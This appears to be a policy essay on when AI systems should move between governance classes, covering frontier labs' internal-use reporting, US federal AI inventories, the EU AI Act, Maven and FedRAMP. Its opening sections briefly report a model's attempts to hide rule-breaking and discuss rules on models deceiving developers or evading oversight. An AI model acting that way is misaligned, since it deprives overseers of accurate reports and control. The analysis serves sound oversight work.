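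Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes. Zvi points out that the trust had not requested one for the August report. These checks can expose a bad decision, but mostly after staff have been using the model for some time.

The 30-day rule has also become narrower. In version 3.0, it covered chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, but in version 3.4 it covers only the last two. The change is understandable because outsiders have less opportunity to misuse a model that only employees can use, but employees and intruders can misuse it too. The rule now compares a model with those Anthropic has already analysed in public, so a series of small, unreported improvements should still trigger a report eventually.

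A better rule would set a deadline for the decision and leave the answer to the company. For example, it could require Anthropic to record, within 14 days of wide internal use, whether a model poses significantly greater risks and why, and to do so again after major changes to the model. For Mythos Preview, the first decision would have been due by 10 March and any publication by 9 April, two days after the analysis appeared. The rule would have placed almost no extra burden on the company in this case, and an auditor could have checked whether it met the deadline.

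### What other companies and the law require

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also extended their safety policies to some internal use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers significant agents deployed only inside the company if they represent a substantial advance in capability. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Neither policy sets a fixed testing period like Anthropic's 24 hours, although a safety case could be much more thorough than a one-day check.

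California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also deal with internal use:

| | When it reaches internal use | What the company does | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A model could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed | Publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining this | The public |
| OpenAI's framework | An internal agent is a substantial advance in capability | Assesses its capabilities and safeguards | Company reviewers and leaders |
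| Google DeepMind's framework | Large-scale use of a model that reaches a research threshold | Reviews a safety case | Company reviewers |
| SB 53 | A large developer decides to use a model "extensively internally" | Reviews its risk assessments and safeguards, and sends summaries to the state | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| EU code of practice | A signatory develops a model for the EU market | Assesses risks during development and describes internal use in its safety report | The European Commission's AI Office |

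In every row, the company is the first to judge whether its model or its use qualifies. None of these rules requires an outsider's approval before employees start using a model.

SB 53 is the most direct of the legal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. This is stronger than a reporting deadline triggered by a finding of danger, because summaries are due even when the company finds none.

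Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Mythos Preview's attempts to hide rule-breaking might have counted as this kind of deception, but Anthropic could argue that they did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk, since it judged the overall risk very low. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public would not normally learn how Anthropic had classified the attempts.

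In the EU, most duties depend on placing a model on the market. A recital in the AI Act excludes purely internal processes if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product may not fit that exclusion, but the text does not settle the point. Under the code of practice, the safety report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. However, the report is normally due only when the model reaches the market, and staff may have used it for months by then.

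Anthropic plans to keep its Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, internal. Zvi reports that it scored 62.8% on a measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Without a release to outsiders, Model 2 would not trigger SB 53's public transparency report, and it probably would not trigger a safety report in the EU. The public learned about it from a Risk Report that Anthropic publishes under its own voluntary policy.

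## Moving a system from one class to another

Reclassification is a recorded move of a system to a higher or lower governance class, which changes the duties that apply to it. For example, releasing Model 2 to outsiders would bring heavier duties.

A system's class usually combines its stage and its risk class. Stage is how far the system has got, from development through pilot and deployment to retirement. Risk class is how much harm its output could do, such as ordinary or high-impact. Under M-25-21, the minimum practices apply in full only to a use that is high-impact and in operation, and is not an exempt pilot. A department with a deployed high-impact tool can therefore remove the duties either by taking the tool out of use or by concluding that it is not high-impact. Taking it out of use should change what staff do the next day, whereas a new risk label may change only a spreadsheet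 entry.

### The steps of a reclassification

Suppose that in the eighth month of the pilot, an auditor at the hypothetical benefits office finds that caseworkers no longer open the files the sorting tool marks as straightforward, and proposes moving the tool from pilot to production. Caseworkers and claimants' advisers should also be able to propose this, because they may see the problem first and the project team has little reason to report it. If a threshold indicator crosses its cut-off, the proposal should be automatic.

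Moving a tool down should require stronger evidence than moving it up. If the office wrongly moves a tool up, it wastes staff time but can correct the mistake later. A wrong move down removes the monitoring and appeals that would have revealed the mistake. A large share of unopened files should therefore be enough to justify a move up. To move a tool down, the office should have to show that the use has changed or that the original classification was based on a factual error, and someone outside the project should check the evidence.

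A manager from outside the project then decides, by a set date, whether to reclassify the tool and whether to keep it running while the office works to meet the new class's requirements. Stopping the tool protects claimants only if staff can still do the work by hand. If they cannot, an abrupt stop could leave people without money, so it may be better to keep the tool for a few weeks with temporary protections.

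The entry in the office's register might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | From pilot to production, effective 1 September |
| Proposed by | Internal auditor |
| Evidence | Logs of unopened files, and a six-week delay for claims marked for investigation |
| Decided by | Head of appeals, who has no role in the project |
| Until the duties are in place | Caseworkers read every file and take claims in date order |
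| Duties still missing | Impact assessment and appeal route, due in 60 days, or the tool stops |
| Past cases | Staff review the marked claims that are still waiting, oldest first, and write to the claimants |
| Appeal | The project team has 14 days, and the production duties apply meanwhile |

The entry on past cases is easy to forget. A new class normally applies from its start date, but the tool had been delaying claimants for months before anyone reclassified it, and they never had an appeal route.

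The production duties should apply during an appeal because the team could otherwise postpone them by appealing. Claimants should be able to challenge a later downgrade because they would lose protection. Reversing the decision should require the same steps as making it, as well as new evidence.

### Determinations and waivers

M-25-21 includes some of these steps. When an official notifies the chief AI officer in writing that a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition, the chief AI officer must give that determination to OMB on request. The department must normally also publish a summary of it with the justification. A department with no active determinations must say so publicly.

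Under Vought's memorandum, the chief AI officer can also revisit any determination at any time, not only after an incident or at an annual review, and conclude that the use is high-impact. But nothing obliges the officer to do so, and the officer's other duties include promoting AI adoption across the department. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, adds that some chief AI officers are serving in an acting capacity or combine the role with unrelated work. A busy officer who is also responsible for promoting AI may not look for uses to restrict.

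The memorandum clearly requires the written notice only for uses on the list. A department can also label a use high-impact because it meets the general definition, and the memorandum is less clear about what the department must write down if it later removes that label. The officer must track determinations centrally, and the duty to publish covers "each individual determination", which could be read broadly enough to include removing the label. On a narrower reading, the department can remove it without a public explanation.

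A waiver exempts a system from a specific required practice without changing its risk class. This is more transparent than a downgrade because anyone reading the inventory can see that the use is high-impact and which protection is missing. The chief AI officer must decide personally and can revoke the waiver at any time. Departments seem reluctant to use waivers, or at least to disclose them. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* examined 20 compliance plans from 2025 and found none that confirmed an approved waiver.

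By April 2026 the Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. But the inventory listed the tool as not high-impact, and tools in that class don't require the review. Staff may have recorded the waiver out of caution, or the risk label may have been wrong.

### What departments did by 3 April 2026

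When the compliance deadline for existing high-impact uses arrived on 3 April 2026, some departments moved uses to a different class. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on the results, after its journalists contacted 28 agencies and looked at their updated inventories. Four departments made changes that removed duties:

| Department | Change in the inventory | Kind of change | What would show that it was real |
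|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Four deployed high-impact uses became pre-deployment or retired | Stage | Logs in which no staff member received an output after the change |
| State | A high-impact pilot became retired | Stage | A closing report, closed accounts, and no successor under another name |
| Energy | Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 became not high-impact | Risk class | Records of what staff use the tools for |
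| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | A records management system became not high-impact | Risk class | A description of what its output determines, checked against real cases |

Veterans Affairs did the most paperwork, filling in the nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved back four of the 94 uses it had previously listed as deployed, or about 4%, so relabelling was not the main way it met the deadline.

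A completed inventory field shows only what the department reported. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and nobody had completed the independent review.

The four withdrawals at Veterans Affairs may be the best outcome in the table, since the memorandum requires agencies to stop non-compliant uses. If a clinician still receives output from a tool listed as pre-deployment, the new stage is wrong. If a tool returns in the next inventory as deployed with its fields complete, the department probably used the time to catch up on the requirements, but if the same function returns under a new name with the fields blank, the withdrawal was probably only a change of label.

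The State Department's change is harder to interpret because a spokesperson told FedScoop that the department had decommissioned none of its AI uses. The change and the statement could be consistent if the pilot finished or if its function moved into another product. In the second case, people could still be subject to the same output without an inventory entry.

Energy's change could easily be a correction. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is a general office assistant, and drafting an email is not a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But an employee could also use it to compare job applicants, and AI used for federal hiring is presumed high-impact under M-25-21. The problem is greater with Copilot Studio because staff can build their own agents with it, so a single entry may cover both an agent that answers questions about the lunch menu and one that screens security requests.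 One risk label for such a product means little unless the department also restricts what staff may do with it.

Another possible explanation is that Energy concluded the practices did not apply to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which submitted both Copilot entries. A contractor runs the laboratory for the government, and the memorandum's definition of an agency excludes facilities of that kind. If so, the inventory should record that the laboratory is not covered, rather than that the uses are low-impact. Energy did not respond to FedScoop, but its 2025 compliance plan describes a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact. Publishing the completed checklists for the two Copilot entries would answer most of these questions.

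The right label for the EPA's records system depends on what the system does. If it files documents by heading and staff can easily move them, the new label is probably right. If its output determines which records the agency destroys or releases to the public, a mistake could do lasting harm. The EPA was still confirming the status of its AI uses when it changed the label, so the change is consistent with a genuine correction, but the agency had not finished checking. Its one remaining deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements. The memorandum required the agency to stop using that tool unless it had waived the missing practices.

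The timing of these changes is only weak evidence that they were made to avoid duties, because people often check neglected records when a deadline approaches, and some of the old labels may really have been too cautious. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence. Honest corrections should sometimes move a use into the class with more duties, but FedScoop describes no individual use that moved from not high-impact to high-impact. However, its reporters were asking whether departments had met the deadline, so they may have missed some moves in that direction.

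The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. Its earlier inventory had no risk levels, so outsiders cannot tell which other uses, if any, were high-impact before the deadline.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had not published updated inventories by the time of FedScoop's April report, and did not respond to its questions. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, which may explain its delay. The missing inventories do not prove that these departments broke the rules, but they leave outsiders with even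 less to check than a doubtful label would.

Late or missing disclosures also predate M-25-21. Langevin cites a 2023 study which found that nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish the AI inventories that earlier rules required.

### NASA's software classes

All the April changes to individual uses reduced duties. NASA has a rule for moving any kind of software to a higher or lower class. NASA sorts software into six classes, from A, for human spaceflight, to F, for general office and business systems. The class depends on how NASA uses the software, how critical the larger system is, how much people depend on it, how complex it is and how much NASA has invested. Higher classes carry more requirements for design, testing and documentation.

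NASA's Class E covers software that engineers write to explore a design idea, as long as nobody uses it to make decisions for an operational system in Classes A to C. If a spacecraft team began to rely on an engineer's experimental script to plan manoeuvres, the script would leave Class E even if nobody had changed its code. NASA's test is therefore based on decision authority, while many definitions of a pilot use size or duration.

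The project manager classifies the software, and NASA's safety organisation makes an independent assessment. If the software later moves to a higher or lower class, the manager must update the project's plan to meet the new requirements and start changing any affected contracts. The project must keep a record of each classification throughout its life, so a later reviewer can see who lowered a class and when.

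The rule can fail when one team emails a script to another, because the manager responsible for its original class may not know that the second team has it. Bringing the script up to the standards of its new class later can also take a lot of work, since engineers may have no written requirements to test it against. Rewriting it can be less work than documenting it.

### Modification and changed purpose in the EU

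Under the EU's AI Act, a system can move to a higher class in two main ways. One is that a customer changes the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer might buy a general writing assistant and start using it to rank job applicants. The employer then takes on the duties of a supplier, including a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the Act's requirements. The original supplier must provide the necessary information and help, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

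The other way is a substantial modification, which is a change after release that the supplier did not plan for in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the supplier assessed the system. A high-risk system then needs a new assessment. A customer who makes such a modification takes over the supplier's duties.

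If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the supplier planned in advance and the original assessment covered do not count as substantial modifications. This avoids a new assessment every time the system adjusts a weight, but it works only if the supplier set meaningful limits on how far the system could change.

These rules apply when the product or its purpose changes, so they can miss a change in how people use it. Suppose a lender has a tool that checks only whether loan applications are complete. The supplier documents that the tool is exempt from the high-risk duties because it performs a narrow procedural task. Over the next year, loan officers stop looking at applications that the tool marks as incomplete, including many that are actually complete. The software and its stated purpose have not changed, but the tool now determines who gets considered for a loan.

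The Act partly remedies this. If a national authority has good reason to think that a supplier wrongly classified a listed system as not high-risk, it can evaluate the system and require the supplier to comply. It can also fine a supplier that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. This is a stronger check on downgrades than anything in M-25-21, where the department's own officer makes the final decision. But the authority first has to learn what the loan officers are doing.

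None of this has been tested in practice, because the duties for listed systems start only in December 2027. Systems already in service by then will generally be exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those of public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### Maven becomes a permanent programme

The Maven Smart System shows what can happen when a system changes stage late. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to use AI to find objects in drone footage. The current software, made by Palantir, combines many sources of intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and ranks the weapons available to strike them.

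On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the system a programme of record, which is a formally approved acquisition programme with its own line in the budget, by the end of September. In a memo quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), he described this as a move from "a promising initiative" to an "enduring, joint, and fully supported capability". Another part of Project Maven, at the agency that analyses satellite and aerial images, had already become one in 2023.

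The "initiative" was already large by the time of the memo. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. A Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every regional and functional combatant command was using it.

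The new status affects more than funding. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the armed services do not start work on training and maintenance until they see that a system is a programme of record. If she is right, tens of thousands of people were using a targeting system before the services had organised formal training for it. In his memo, Feinberg also promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability, and put oversight in one office.

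Probasco also makes the best case for having waited to make Maven a programme of record. She thinks Maven succeeded because it had very little structure, and that it would not have grown as it did if the change had come earlier. That is plausible, since users could ask for a feature and get it quickly. But growth is a poor measure of whether a targeting system is safe. The department could also have required training and independent testing without giving the system a permanent budget.

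Maven keeps running during the transition. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the memo contains almost two dozen instructions, and that officials should adjust the timelines if a task would "negatively impact delivery" of the system to troops. This flexibility is reasonable in wartime, when losing the system could put soldiers at risk. But it also allows new controls to be postponed whenever they slow delivery, and the reported terms do not limit what the system may do in the meantime.

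By late September, Maven had more than 100,000 users, and officials credited it with helping the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. It had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), so returning to the old systems would be difficult. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that wider licensing took effect on 1 October. More users and licences are evidence that the department is treating Maven as permanent, but they do not show whether the department has carried out the promised testing.

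Permanent status also does not settle how much authority the software should have. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the military could start targeting directly from the system, instead of using it to suggest targets for people to review. That would be a much more consequential change than a new budget line, and it should require a separate decision.

### GAO's review of ten military uses

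Outsiders cannot follow such changes at the Pentagon through the federal inventory, because M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems and the Pentagon does not have to list its individual uses. They depend more on audits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026. The report examined how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI.

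GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* summarises the answers:

| Question about the selected use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the department's responsible AI principles? | Four said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor its output after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
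| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body, or has work on one begun? | Nine said yes |

More offices had oversight bodies, or were creating them, than had identified risks or knew that monitoring would take place. A committee is easier to set up than a monitoring system, so having one is weak evidence that a use is ready for a stricter class. Ten selected uses cannot represent the 378 that officials had counted by February 2026, and some offices may have improved since the survey in mid-2025. But three offices could not answer the question about monitoring, which is worrying because an office cannot responsibly deploy a system without knowing who will monitor it.

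An office could be willing to move a system into a stricter class and still be unable to carry out the checks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models.

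The Pentagon leaves most of this work to its separate parts, with guidance from a central office. The council that was supposed to help them coordinate did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the central responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the other seven while the department was restructuring it. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but GAO still listed both as open in late October.

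## Arguments for and against formal reclassification

A formal reclassification takes evidence, meetings and paperwork. A well-run organisation might manage without one, adding safeguards as a tool becomes more important. The case for a formal step is that many organisations will not do this unprompted:

1. A system's duties depend on its label.
2. A system's authority can grow without anyone deciding that it should.
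3. The people who run a pilot gain from keeping the label.
4. The label should therefore change on criteria that those people do not control.

### Testing the premises

The duties that apply to an AI use under M-25-21 depend on its label. In April 2026, four departments removed duties from AI uses by changing inventory entries. Definitions can also reduce the number of systems that agencies list. In July 2025, GAO reported that the Department of Energy and NASA had listed fewer AI uses than the year before, which officials attributed to a clarified definition of research and development.

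However, many laws apply whether or not a system is labelled a pilot. Data protection law covers a pilot that makes decisions about people, and Canada's directive seems to apply from the first real case. More rules like these would help, but labels would still matter because they also determine practical matters under an organisation's own policies, such as whether anyone monitors errors. A legal duty also does little for a claimant if the office wrongly believes that its pilot is exempt.

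Cloud software provides a well-documented example of a system outgrowing its approval. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services that US departments use. In March 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported on FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a set of Microsoft services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department did its own review and deployed the product in early 2020. FedRAMP started its review that April, but never got the diagrams it wanted showing how the product encrypts data as it moves.

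The review took most of five years. Departments could use GCC High during the review, so it spread across the government and the defence industry. FedRAMP authorised it in December 2024, largely because so many departments already used it. ProPublica has since presented the case as a warning for federal AI adoption.

People did make a decision at each stage. A Justice Department official approved the deployment, and other departments chose to follow. At the hypothetical benefits office, managers added two more teams to the pilot. Saying "nobody decided" can give the people who made these choices a convenient excuse. It is more accurate to say that people decided on each small step, but nobody decided whether the result was acceptable. This weaker premise is enough for the argument, because formal reclassification forces someone to make that overall decision.

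New York City's hiring law offers only suggestive evidence that people prefer the label with fewer duties. The law requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but gives them substantial discretion to decide whether their tools are covered. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers may have been avoiding the law, or few of them may have used tools that it covers, and an outsider cannot tell which.

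Some people have also clearly wanted the more demanding classification. Permanent status brought Maven a budget line, and Microsoft wanted FedRAMP authorisation because it helps to sell to the government. Justice Department officials pushed for it too, since they would have taken the blame if hackers had breached an unauthorised product they had deployed.

People who run a system sometimes gain from having it classified as production, for instance because they want the budget that comes with that status. But they are no better placed to judge the system's readiness than people who avoid production status because of the paperwork, since both have a stake in the answer. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues on similar grounds that the people who design and deploy AI agents should not be the only ones overseeing how much authority those agents get. It recommends independent oversight,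 for instance by internal auditors or a board's risk committee.

However, an independent decision-maker may know too little, since the project team understands the tool and produces most of the evidence. Caputo describes how US courts handle a similar problem with expert agencies. A judge who cannot assess a technical decision can still check whether the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record. The Supreme Court has also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws that give them their powers. A team that decides for itself whether its pilot is still "limited" has the kind of freedom the Court took away from agencies. The team should supply the evidence and argue its case, but somebody else should decide what the limit means.

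### Two offices with the same tool

In a hypothetical case, two benefits offices use the same tool on the same kinds of claims. In both, caseworkers approve straightforward claims from a list, and claims marked for investigation wait six weeks longer. One office calls the tool a pilot, the other calls it a production system, and only the second offers an appeal.

A claimant who waits six extra weeks for money is equally badly off whether the system is called a pilot or a production system. The label can justify different duties only if it reflects some other difference, such as consent, a planned end or a commitment to learn.

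Consent could matter if claimants in the pilot knew about the tool and could choose a caseworker instead. People can reasonably agree to try something less proven, perhaps in the hope of a faster answer. But the choice has to be real, and someone who needs money for rent cannot easily refuse the tool if the manual queue is twice as long. The caseworkers' agreement to take part does not replace the claimants' consent.

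A planned end limits the total harm a pilot can do. Suppose two offices each handle 500 claims every three months, and the tool wrongly delays 2% of them. The office running a three-month pilot would wrongly delay 10 people, while the office running a production system would delay 40 a year for as long as the system runs. A long impact assessment costs about the same in both offices, so it may be worth doing only for the production system. The cost of an appeal process depends largely on how many people use it, and a claimant wrongly delayed during the pilot needs it as much as one delayed in production. A planned end can therefore justify postponing duties with a high fixed cost, but not those that protect individual claimants.

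A commitment to learn could justify some risk because the results may help future claimants. But the two offices have the same staff habits, so the pilot office is learning no more than the other. If it were serious about learning, it would have caseworkers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the tool's output. That would mean more monitoring during the pilot than in production, which makes sense because the office knows less about the tool at that stage.

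These justifications weaken once the end date passes. People who agreed to a three-month trial did not agree to an eighth month, although the office could ask new claimants for their consent. A new end date limits the harm only if the office would stop on that date, which becomes harder to believe with each extension.

The commitment to learn can last longer, for example if tribunals have not yet ruled on early cases, but the office can usually wait for those rulings without putting new claims through the tool. If it needs more claims, it should be able to say how many and what it expects to learn from them. Otherwise the two offices differ only in name and should have the same duties.

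### Whether to draw a line at all

Critics of formal reclassification object that a pilot's risk grows gradually. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds set discrete boundaries, and that thresholds favour whatever is easy to measure. If full duties begin at 500 claims, the 501st claimant gets protections that the 499th did not, though the tool treated both the same way. Critics conclude that duties should start on the first day and grow with the risk.

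The argument for scaling duties gradually with risk is persuasive for duties that come in degrees. An office can check 5% of cases or 50%, and test a tool for a day or a month. Other duties, such as having a named owner or giving claimants a right of appeal, are either in place or not. A fully continuous system would also need someone to keep measuring the risk and adjusting the duties, and a neglected pilot lacks that attention. It therefore makes sense to scale monitoring and testing from the start, and to set a fixed point at which the all-or-nothing duties begin.

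### Staying just under the threshold

A fixed threshold gives people a reason to stay below it. Economists call this bunching, because firm sizes or contract values cluster just under the threshold.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, studied public purchasing in Colombia, where buyers can use a less demanding procedure if a contract's estimated value is below the limit for an open tender. They found 3,157 more purchases just under this limit than a smooth distribution would predict, and 49,631 more under a lower limit for small purchases. The limits change every January with the minimum wage, and the excess purchases move with them, so a preference for round numbers cannot explain the pattern.

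In Colombia, the purchases bunched under the tender limit attracted about half as many bidders as those just above it. The law lets buyers enlarge a contract by up to 50% after awarding it, and 46% of the bunched purchases later exceeded the limit. A manager could do much the same with an AI pilot by getting approval for 450 claims when full duties start at 500, then extending the pilot.

Rules that start on a set date can have a similar effect. Colombia bans most direct contracting for several months around presidential elections. Direct contracts fell by 95% during the ban but rose by 209% in the two weeks before it.

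A threshold can also discourage growth. Until 2009, Finnish firms with more than €50,500 of yearly capital depreciation paid a higher payroll tax rate. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, found that this left 18% fewer firms above the threshold than there would otherwise have been. The shortfall extended to firms with more than eight times that depreciation, because a firm that holds back one year starts the next from a lower base. In France, where many labour laws begin at 50 employees, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated that these rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Similarly, if using an AI tool in a second office would trigger full duties, an organisation might keep a useful tool in one office.

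Companies do not always bunch below regulatory thresholds. *Adults in the room?* (2023) found no apparent bunching among small firms that could skip an audit by staying under certain size limits. Results for US public companies are mixed. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found significant bunching under several thresholds and estimated that the rules cost a median company 4.1% of its market value. But *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found only modest bunching under a $75 million threshold, and almost none between 2010 and 2015.

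The amount of bunching is also an uncertain guide to the cost of the rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021), an earlier summary of the research by Ewens and colleagues, explains that firms have no reason to avoid rules that cost nothing, so more bunching implies higher costs. However, a firm facing expensive rules may not bunch if staying small would cost it even more.

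The best defence against gaming a reclassification threshold is to choose one that people can avoid crossing only by behaving better. An office can stay below a limit on the number of claims by splitting one pilot into two, which helps nobody. Staff can stay below a limit on the share of unopened files only by opening more of them, and planted errors can show whether they read them. This limit also lets a tool expand to more offices as long as staff keep reviewing its output properly.

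### What full duties cost

The full duties of a production system can be expensive enough to end a useful pilot. The best figures come from FedRAMP, although its security reviews differ from AI governance. In GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), eight cloud companies estimated that seeking authorisation had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million. Most of the departments' estimates for sponsoring a service were between $69,000 and $400,000. These figures are rough because some companies counted only the outside assessor, while others included staff time and upgrades.

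Such costs fall hardest on small trials. A $200,000 approval would add $400 per claim to a trial with 500 claims, but $2 per claim to a system that handles 100,000. Approval can also cause delays. The General Services Administration (GSA), NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that waiting for FedRAMP authorisations had delayed their purchases of generative AI.

Critics add that burdensome rules lead people to hide their use of AI. Nine agencies reported using unauthorised cloud services in early fiscal year 2023, but this is weak evidence that burdensome rules were the cause. GAO partly blamed poor monitoring by OMB, and officials at two departments said some services met specific needs or predated FedRAMP. Still, hidden use of AI would be easy to miss. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish the activity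 of AI agents from that of people.

Much of the delay depends on how an organisation designs its approvals. 18F (2018), a US government digital services team, reported that approvals in its division of GSA took more than six months before a redesign and less than one month afterwards. GSA (2025) reported that approval times in FedRAMP, which it runs, fell from an average of over a year to about five weeks. The five-week figure may leave out most of a company's preparation, because FedRAMP (2025) gives under five weeks as the typical time for its own review. FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026) reports that some companies got authorisation in under two months through a newer, more automated process.

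Faster approvals are an improvement only if the reviews are still good. People who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that staff cuts had left it little more than a rubber stamp, while GSA says oversight has become stronger.

*The Integrator Advantage* argues that governance is what allows autonomous systems to leave the pilot stage. This is true when customers or regulators demand evidence, but it does not help a small team with a good idea and no budget. It is better to postpone the expensive duties during a short trial and keep those that protect individuals, such as providing an appeal route. Without one, a claimant may be harmed by an error that the office did not pay to correct.

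### False confidence

People may stop checking a system once it has passed a formal review. FedRAMP encourages this by design, since departments can rely on its authorisation instead of repeating the review themselves. When it authorised Microsoft's GCC High, its reviewers had examined only two of the product's many services in detail and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP attached a warning about unknown risks but gave the product the same basic status as others. Tony Sager, a former computer scientist at the National Security Agency, called the result "security theater". Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and that its products meet the requirements.

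The same could happen with AI. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes combining test results, legal compliance and governance into one decision on whether an agent is ready for production. This makes clear who must decide, but a manager who sees only the final verdict would not know which part was weakest. Anthropic's 24-hour review also missed the behaviour that later worried the company most.

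However, without FedRAMP's review, departments would have had no warning about GCC High. The authorisation failed as a safeguard mainly because it came after refusal had become impractical, so there is a case for deciding earlier and limiting use until the decision is made. An approval should also have an expiry date and list what reviewers could not check as prominently as what they approved.

### Judgement and fixed criteria

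Fixed criteria can produce silly results. A tool that suggests meeting times could run a year past its planned end without hurting anyone, while a tool that recommends removing children from their parents could need full duties from its first case. An experienced reviewer would treat the two differently without a formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites Ebers's criticism that the AI Act's risk categories are predefined and inflexible.

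Judgement without a standard is hard to check, and can be unfair to the people under review. Microsoft's representative complained that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted, so "there was always something missing". FedRAMP's reviewers replied that they had asked no more of Microsoft than of other companies. With a clear standard, the two sides might have settled the dispute in months.

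Criteria such as an end date or a share of unopened files can determine when someone must make a decision, and a reviewer can then judge the case and give written reasons. The owner of the meeting tool would have to spend ten minutes explaining why it was harmless, but that is worth doing to make sure that somebody looks at the other tool.

### Designs between one line and none

Several designs fall between a single strict line and no line at all. They answer the objections to different degrees:

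| Design | Risk is continuous | People stay under the line | Full duties cost too much | Approval breeds false confidence | Cases vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that rise in steps | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Little | Partly |
| Pilots that lapse unless renewed | Little | Partly | Little | Partly | Partly |
| A presumption of production | Little | Partly | Partly | Little | Mostly |
| Outside audit of labels | Little | Mostly | Little | Partly | Partly |

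Leading AI developers already introduce controls in steps. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how their safety frameworks define capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls. Steps also weaken the incentive to stay below any one threshold. If full duties take 400 hours of work and all begin at once, a team saves 400 hours by staying below the threshold. With four equal steps, staying below any one of them saves only 100 hours. But there are then four thresholds to monitor and argue about.

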